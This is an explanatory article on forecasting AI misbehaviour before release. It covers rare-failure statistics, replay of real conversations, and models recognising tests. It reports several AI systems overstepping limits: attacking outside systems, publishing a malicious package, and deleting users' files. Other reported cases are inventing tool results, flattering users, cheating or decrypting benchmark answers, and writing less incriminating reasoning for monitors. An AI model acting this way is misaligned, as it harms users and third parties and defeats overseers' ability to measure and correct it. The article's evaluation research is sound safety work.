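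Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, yet at a million conversations a day it would happen about every ten days. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If all such failures came from a known 1% of conversations, 500,000 conversations from that group would contain five failures on average, and the testers would divide the observed rate by 100 to get the rate across all conversations. This would not help with failures in conversations that nobody thought risky.

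### Forecasting from near misses

A test can show no failures even if the model would occasionally comply with some of the requests in it. A model might comply with a request once in 10,000 tries, and that request is more worrying than one it would never answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict failures in much larger deployments.

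Researchers first measure the probability, *p*, that each test query produces the harmful output. If that output is a specific sentence, they can calculate *p* from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Otherwise, they estimate it by sampling many answers. They convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer queries.

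On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of *p* by the same proportion, which is a third in this invented example.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·¹⁹, or 6.5% |

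A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful output. Yet according to the forecast, a million queries would probably include one that produces harmful output about once in 15 tries.

The method assumes that people will send the same mix of queries after release as in the test. Attackers who learn from failed attempts break that assumption. The method also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. Because only ten queries determine the line, one unusual query can tilt it considerably.

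Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the result for the worst query in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were off by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

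In a smaller and more realistic test, which sampled full answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would work in more than half of attempts. Even the largest deployments in the study had far fewer queries than the billions that popular models receive. For now, the method is better suited to deciding which behaviours need more testing than to proving that a model is safe. A low forecast gives less assurance than the 3/N rule, which needs no assumption about the shape of the tail.

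### Succeeding every time

An average score can hide how often a model fails someone who relies on it repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. The prompts set tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture.

The Google researchers ran each prompt six times and calculated a consistency score, the chance that four of those runs, chosen at random, would all be correct. If five of the six are correct, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the consistency score is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the failure. They then multiplied the scores of the four prompts in a family to get the family's score, which is the chance that all 16 answers are right.

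The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the family measure. The last column of the table shows what the family score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | One try | All 16 answers right | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
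| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The actual scores are much higher than they would be if failures were independent, because failures cluster on particular prompts. This clustering makes repeated runs less informative, but it also makes the models more dependable on the other prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time and half from prompts with mixed results. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

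These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had caused at least one model to fail. Individual people answered 91% of the original prompts in the final set correctly, and for 63% of the prompts, all four people who tried them were right. Some of Opus 5.5's failures were refusals, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points. The intervals are also wide, at 92.4% ± 4.3 for Astra and 85.8% ± 5.8 for Neon.

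Consistency matters for safeguards too, because a developer who relies on the model to refuse a dangerous request needs it to refuse every time.

### Scores close to a threshold

Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 65% of a certain kind of hacking task. On a test of 100 tasks, one model scores 62%, with an interval of 52% to 71%, and another scores 68%, with an interval of 58% to 76%. Only the second gets the safeguards, although these scores give little reason to think it is more capable. A paired comparison might show which model is more capable, but it would not settle whether either meets the 65% threshold.

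Testers can miss a model that is above the threshold or raise a false alarm about one that is below it. The table shows how often each error would happen if the tasks were independent.

| Number of tasks | Score that triggers safeguards | Chance of missing a model whose true rate is 70% | Chance of a false alarm for a model whose true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 12% | 18% |
| 100 | 60% | 1% | 54% |
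| 400 | 65% | 1% | 2% |

Lowering the trigger to 60% nearly eliminates the misses, but more than half of the models with a true rate of 60% would get safeguards they do not need. That may be worthwhile when a false alarm causes a few weeks' delay and a miss could lead to deaths. Quadrupling the number of tasks reduces both kinds of error.

A developer could also agree to treat a model as below the threshold only if the whole 95% interval is below it. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 65%, the model would have to score 55% or less. A larger test would allow a higher score, so the developer would have a reason to pay for more tasks. If the rule used only the score, a model that is actually above the threshold would be more likely to pass a small, noisy test than a large one.

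## Predicting how a model will behave once released

After release, a model might often invent facts, delete files it should have left alone or encourage a user's delusions. To measure propensities like these, testers have to reproduce the conditions of ordinary use. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens at those settings, and its capability tests at maximum effort.

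### Written prompts, hard prompts and staged scenarios

The simplest method is to write prompts by hand. In one test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. Testers count how often the final answer fails to mention this. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. A test like this compares models on one known fault, but it can't measure how often users will encounter it, which depends on how often a search tool breaks in real use.

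Hard prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models responded badly. OpenAI introduced them because its models had become too good at its standard tests. Models fail on hard prompts far more often than in everyday use. According to figures from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.1 produced harassing content in response to 29.4% of the hard harassment prompts, about 400 times the rate of 0.0704% in real responses.

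Tests on hard prompts can also give the wrong answer about which of two models is safer. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. How testers choose the prompts can also distort the comparison. Suppose two models each mishandle 1% of requests, but not the same ones. On a set of prompts that the first model failed, the second would look much safer, although users would see failures equally often from both.

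In a staged scenario, testers invent a situation that gives the model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. They can build each scenario by hand or use an automated auditor, a model that sets up the situation, plays the user and the tools, and adapts to what the tested model does. AISI used a version of one such auditor, Anthropic's Petri, to put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the test, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Because the rate depends so much on the wording, neither figure is Astra's general rate of such attacks. The tests do show that Astra will attack outside targets in some circumstances, and that clear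 instructions make this much less likely.

The Astra system card gives results for the same two models on several tests.

| Test | What testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard hacking tasks, with a poorly secured service planted nearby | Attacks on the planted service, which was off limits | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions | Harmful side effects, such as unauthorised purchases | 18.8% | 3.4% |
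| The same office tasks, with rules on when to ask the user first | The same side effects | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replay of 54,218 real coding tasks | Serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Sol's rate in the first row is about 400 times its rate in the last, partly because the tests count different things. Astra's advantage also varies, from more than fivefold on the office tasks without the rules to about twofold on the replayed tasks.

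The first three rows are stress tests, which are useful for finding the worst a model might do. To turn such a result into a frequency, testers would need to know how often the situation comes up. If a scenario makes a model misbehave half the time and occurs once in 10,000 conversations, it causes 5 incidents per 100,000 conversations. If it occurs once in 10 million, it causes 0.005. Only a sample that resembles real use can show which rate is closer to the truth.

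### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI obtains such a sample by replaying old conversations with a new model, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to a randomly chosen message from the user, and discard everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
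3. Have an automated auditor search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the model that grades each kind, and count the flagged responses. If the grader flags 40 of 200,000 responses, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

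When testers replay conversations, they don't have to think of situations in advance, and models rarely recognise the conversations as tests. The method replays only one response per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

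Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which are the main ones, on 20 April. This was after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

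Replay was best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with hard prompts on nine types of disallowed content across three releases, giving 27 changes. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the prompts could not detect a change. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and hard prompts 9 times, both little better than chance.

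Forecasts of the actual rates were more uneven. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 as incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
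| Stating facts it has indicated are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have done a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Chance can't explain an error that large. The forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three or four cases in about 200,000 replayed conversations, whereas the real rate would have produced about 70.

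Across all 60 forecasts for the three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates was 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

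Williams and colleagues also tested the forecasts formally against this guess. They scored each predicted rate *p* by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where *K* is the number of real incidents in *N* responses and a lower score is better. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The resulting p-value was 0.66, so the study provides no evidence that replay forecasts rates better than assuming no change.

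A few common behaviours dominate this result. Replay lost almost exactly as much on untrue facts as it gained on tool results, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. A clerical error also affected the result. The blind April forecasts first gave a p-value of 0.20, but someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this produced the final figure. In the comparison with rates estimated from hard prompts, replay did better on 6 of 9 types of content, with a p-value of 0.047. The forecasts from before the release had given 0.13, and Williams and colleagues do not count the later figure as confirmation because they corrected errors after seeing the results.

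Replay beat a guess of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which group a behaviour will fall into, but a guess of no change can never predict a rise. Replay correctly predicted that the rate for tool results would rise to about three times its previous level.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a forecast of 20 incidents per 100,000 responses is off by no more than that, a million responses will contain between about 130 and 300 incidents. If it is as far off as the forecast for calculator hacking, a million responses could contain 4,200. A developer can rely on the method to rank problems and notice large changes, but a low forecast does not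 guarantee that a problem will be rare.

In July 2026, OpenAI began publishing its updated forecasts before release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay of GPT-5.5, whereas the earlier study compared replays with real rates. This removes any error that affects both models equally. For example, if the simulation misses half of all incidents, a real rise from 20 to 30 appears as a rise from 10 to 15, which is still 50%. OpenAI predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. It used a lenient significance test, under which about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed, and did not correct for testing many categories at once.

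OpenAI acknowledges in the same card that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Developers can be held to their forecasts only if they keep the old measuring procedure running long enough to complete the fifth step.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release.

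Suppose the real rate of some behaviour is 30 per 100,000, a replay on the new model's own conversations gives 10, and a replay on the old model's conversations gives 12. The first two rates come from the same kind of conversations, so the threefold difference between them comes from the simulated conditions. The two replays use the same simulated conditions, so the 1.2-fold difference between them comes from the change in what users send. The forecast of 12 is too low by a factor of 2.5 rather than three because the two errors partly cancel.

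In the study, the simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. With perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since fixed, between the software they used to generate responses and the real product's. By July, the rates from OpenAI's replay of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations differed from the real rates by a median factor of 1.2. That check covered only disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether forecasts of calculator hacking have improved.

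Changes in what users send are harder to fix, but a developer can reduce their effect by using the most recent conversations. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Product updates during those weeks may explain some of this variation.

### Agents that use tools

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on the state of files and services at that moment. Testers can't give an unreleased model access to the live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool results instead, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

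At first, a judge model shown a real run and a simulated one side by side mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The rate rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. When OpenAI used the method on Astra, the rate was 42.6%.

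In that exercise, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both Astra and Sol. It counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra took 34 such actions and Sol took 73, a reduction of 53%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so Astra was very probably better on these tasks. But Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did. OpenAI cautions that its staff's tasks differ from its customers'.

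Sol's release offers some evidence that replays of coding tasks can identify real problems. Before the launch, OpenAI warned in the system card that the model tended to assume anything was allowed unless the user clearly forbade it, and could be careless with destructive actions. In one replayed task, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them and deleted three others. Soon after the release, users complained that Sol had erased their files and databases (Сизов, 2026, *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*). OpenAI confirmed that this happened but called the cases rare, good-faith mistakes (Jucan, 2026, *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*). A handful of complaints can't show whether the predicted rate was right, but OpenAI had identified the kind of failure in advance. A test in the same system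 card, designed to measure whether models overwrite users' work, had put Sol only slightly below GPT-5.5.

### Replays with public conversations

Outside testers can't see a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They sampled about 100,000 and had five newer models write the final response to each.

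The results were rougher but still informative. The predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat also identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

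Most WildChat conversations are short, and few resemble the work agents do. For the six behaviours most relevant to agents, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. Outsiders also cannot see the models' private reasoning, which the graders of dishonest behaviour normally read. When the graders worked without it, the average error for dishonest behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although predictions about concealed uncertainty became much worse.

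Sheahan and Carroll then had GPT-5.4 judge the responses of 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973. This is surprising because Petri stages high-stakes situations, such as opportunities to deceive or escape oversight, whereas in 3% of the WildChat sample the user just says hello. Perhaps models that behave well in everyday conversations also behave well when the stakes are high. Or perhaps common faults, such as inventing facts, largely determine both scores. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. Until someone finds out, an overall score from an automated auditor is weak evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour, and the results for individual scenarios are more useful.

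### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

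OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated tests before the launch, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

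OpenAI had to decide whether to trust good metrics or a vague unease about the model, and it trusted the metrics. Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake. OpenAI agrees that the decision was wrong and has promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It has also added tests for flattery.

The A/B test used real people with real requests, so an unrepresentative sample was probably not the main problem. The test measured whether users approved of the responses, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also begun rewarding the model in training for users' thumbs-up ratings, which it believes contributed to the problem. The A/B test relied on the same kind of feedback, so it was unlikely to reveal that the feedback was misleading.

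Replaying conversations would have helped only if a grader or an auditor had been looking for flattery. The method can still miss related problems. The later study forecast that one of its 20 behaviours, encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence on the model, would fall slightly from 12.6 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 10.6 with GPT-5.4. The rate instead rose to 32.1. Dependence may develop over many exchanges, and the method replays only one.

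### Misuse, unreliable graders and hidden misbehaviour

A replay can show little about deliberate misuse. The messages in a replayed conversation are fixed, whereas a real attacker who gets a refusal tries something else. New abilities also attract new requests. If the old model could not break into a bank's network, few people will have asked it to, so a replay will provide little evidence of how the new model would respond. The study also left out business customers, software developers who connect to the models directly, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and everyone who had opted out of sharing data. People planning a crime are probably more likely than others to use a temporary chat or to opt out. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so stress tests are still needed for very rare harms as well as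 deliberate misuse.

All the published comparisons with real use come from one company, which chose the behaviours, ran the replays and used models to grade the results. A grader that consistently misses some kind of misbehaviour will miss it both before and after release, so the forecast can match the rate measured after release while both are too low. For a behaviour that occurs in one response in 10,000, people checking the grader would have to read tens of thousands of responses to notice that it was missing cases.

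For dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, graders also rely on a model's written reasoning to judge what it intended, and this evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, and that Astra is much better at controlling what it writes there. Part of the 53% drop in serious misbehaviour could therefore be due to the grader seeing less evidence of it. After examining Sol, METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

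## When the model knows, or wrongly believes, that it is being tested

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its test results may not reflect how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it believes are tests and 10% of those it believes are real. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.9%. If it suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, the rate after release will be 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 9.6%, roughly five times the measured rate. Running more tests would not reduce this error, because it does not come from chance.

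Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It distorts a result only if it changes how the model behaves. For example, a model that misbehaved 10% of the time whatever it believed would get an accurate score even if it recognised every test. Researchers have measured this awareness much more thoroughly than its effect on behaviour.

### How researchers measure recognition

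The most direct way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to show it a transcript and ask if it comes from one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) credits the first systematic measurement to Joe Needham and colleagues, who published it in May 2025. Needham's team gave nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

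Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored higher than its predecessors. But such scores depend partly on the set-up. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Every model that judged the transcripts also rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, so the mix of transcripts can change the ranking.

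Asking a model whether it is being tested alerts it to the possibility. Li and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test without being asked. They also have to assume that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

A model's written reasoning gives a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, since it can recognise one without writing that it has. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

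Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers, trained on this activity, that could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. The classifiers might be responding only to differences in format, so their success does not prove that the models recognized the tests.

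Anthropic uses more elaborate tools to interpret internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results for individual turns in the model's behavioural tests. In 6.5% of turns, the model's internal activity suggested awareness of being tested, but its output did not mention it. In another 0.3%, both the internal activity and the output showed awareness. Someone reading only the output would therefore have missed more than nine in ten of the turns with clear internal signs.

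The latest figures come from automated audits, in which an investigator model examines internal activity and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the audited model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

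| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a strong one. A model that refuses to help with fraud because it suspects a test would count towards the 43%, and so would one that helps because it thinks the victim is imaginary. A developer would need to correct the results upwards in one case and downwards in the other.

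### Ordinary tests, replayed conversations and live traffic

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's recognition of testing in ordinary tests, live ChatGPT traffic and replayed conversations. GPT-5.2 both produced the transcripts and judged them. The researchers also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is grading or overseeing it.

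All three replay rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates. The replay column below gives the highest rates within that range.

| Measure | Ordinary tests | Replayed conversations | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | at most 14% | 5.38% |
| Its reasoning states that it is in a test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | at most 0.05% | 0.018% |
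| Its reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | at most 0.31% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the ordinary tests, both public and private, including question sets and long coding tasks. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`, so keeping a test private does little to disguise it.

Replay also gave a good forecast for GPT-5.4, the next model in the study. It predicted that the model would state in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses that it was being tested, and the real figure was 2.2.

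At the 5.38% rate for live traffic, GPT-5.2 would misclassify about 54,000 of every million real conversations as tests if asked about each one. Many of these mistakes are understandable, since they mostly involve people casually testing the model or asking for help with school assignments. But a model that behaves differently in tests will sometimes behave that way with real users.

### When recognition changes behaviour

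Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, describes work in which removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. He also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

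peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect of a single sentence. The test gave models a tempting opportunity to cheat, with or without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one line in one environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a coding task whose flaws were accidental, so its low cheating rates on deliberate traps may partly reflect its ability to recognise them.

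Other researchers have found little or no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models made good decisions less often in tests than in comparable real work, which is the opposite of what testers usually fear. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test substantially improved its results,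 and telling it a wrong purpose made them substantially worse.

This finding may help reconcile the other results. A model's belief that it is being tested could improve its behaviour, worsen it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the model thinks the test is for. A model that thinks testers are checking its honesty has a reason to be honest. If it thinks they are measuring its skill at a puzzle, it may ignore a warning because the warning seems to be part of the puzzle.

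A model that recognizes a capability test might also distort the result, either by deliberately underperforming or by using its knowledge of the test to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark of hard web searches it was taking and decrypted the answers. This took considerable skill, but a score obtained this way doesn't measure what the benchmark was designed to test.

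### Real systems that models took for part of a test

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, and in September it added a fourth, from January. The tests were capture-the-flag puzzles with fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

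The UK's AISI reported a separate incident in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

In July, Anthropic said that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now considers the behaviour misaligned, because the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and took harmful actions to finish their tasks. It found no sign that the models tried to conceal evidence or had goals beyond the assigned task.

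The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the output of each command it had run, without the rest of the transcript, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but rarely did so while pursuing its task.

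Anthropic then restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan and edited the evidence it saw. With stronger signs of a real network, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the computer was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

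Permission was the important question for Opus 4.7, which already believed the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model kept interacting with its website (69% of runs before, 67% after). A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

Anthropic reported these findings about its own models, and it warns that edited transcripts may produce unrepresentative behaviour. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

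### What to infer from bad behaviour in a test

After these incidents, the fact that a model knew nobody would get hurt is a much weaker reason to dismiss a harmful action in a simulation. A model that acts recklessly whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong. Anthropic suspects that training may encourage models to mistake real situations for simulations, because many training environments are simulations.

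Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results can't show how they would behave on a real network. The automated auditor also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises all the rates.

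Suppose a model acts harmfully in 30% of the tasks it believes are simulated and in none of those it believes are real. In a test it always recognises, it will act harmfully in 30% of tasks. If it mistakes real networks for simulations 5% of the time, its rate of harmful action on them will be 0.05 × 30% = 1.5%. If it makes that mistake 80% of the time, as it might in a hacking exercise with misleading instructions, the rate will be 24%. To predict real harm, testers need to know both how often the model makes this mistake and how it acts when it does.

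When a model behaves well in a test it recognises, this shows that it can behave well, but not that it will when it thinks the consequences are real or that nobody is watching. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Can testers make tests realistic enough?

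Testers can start by removing obvious signs of a test from the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) examined models with fewer than 14 billion weights. A few words in the prompt accounted for much of the smaller models' ability to recognise tests. Rewriting 200 prompts that the models readily recognised as tests flipped their behaviour about 71% of the time. Models with nearly 12 billion weights relied more on remembered benchmarks and on reasoning about the situation. Rewording prompts is therefore likely to work less well on frontier models, which are generally much larger.

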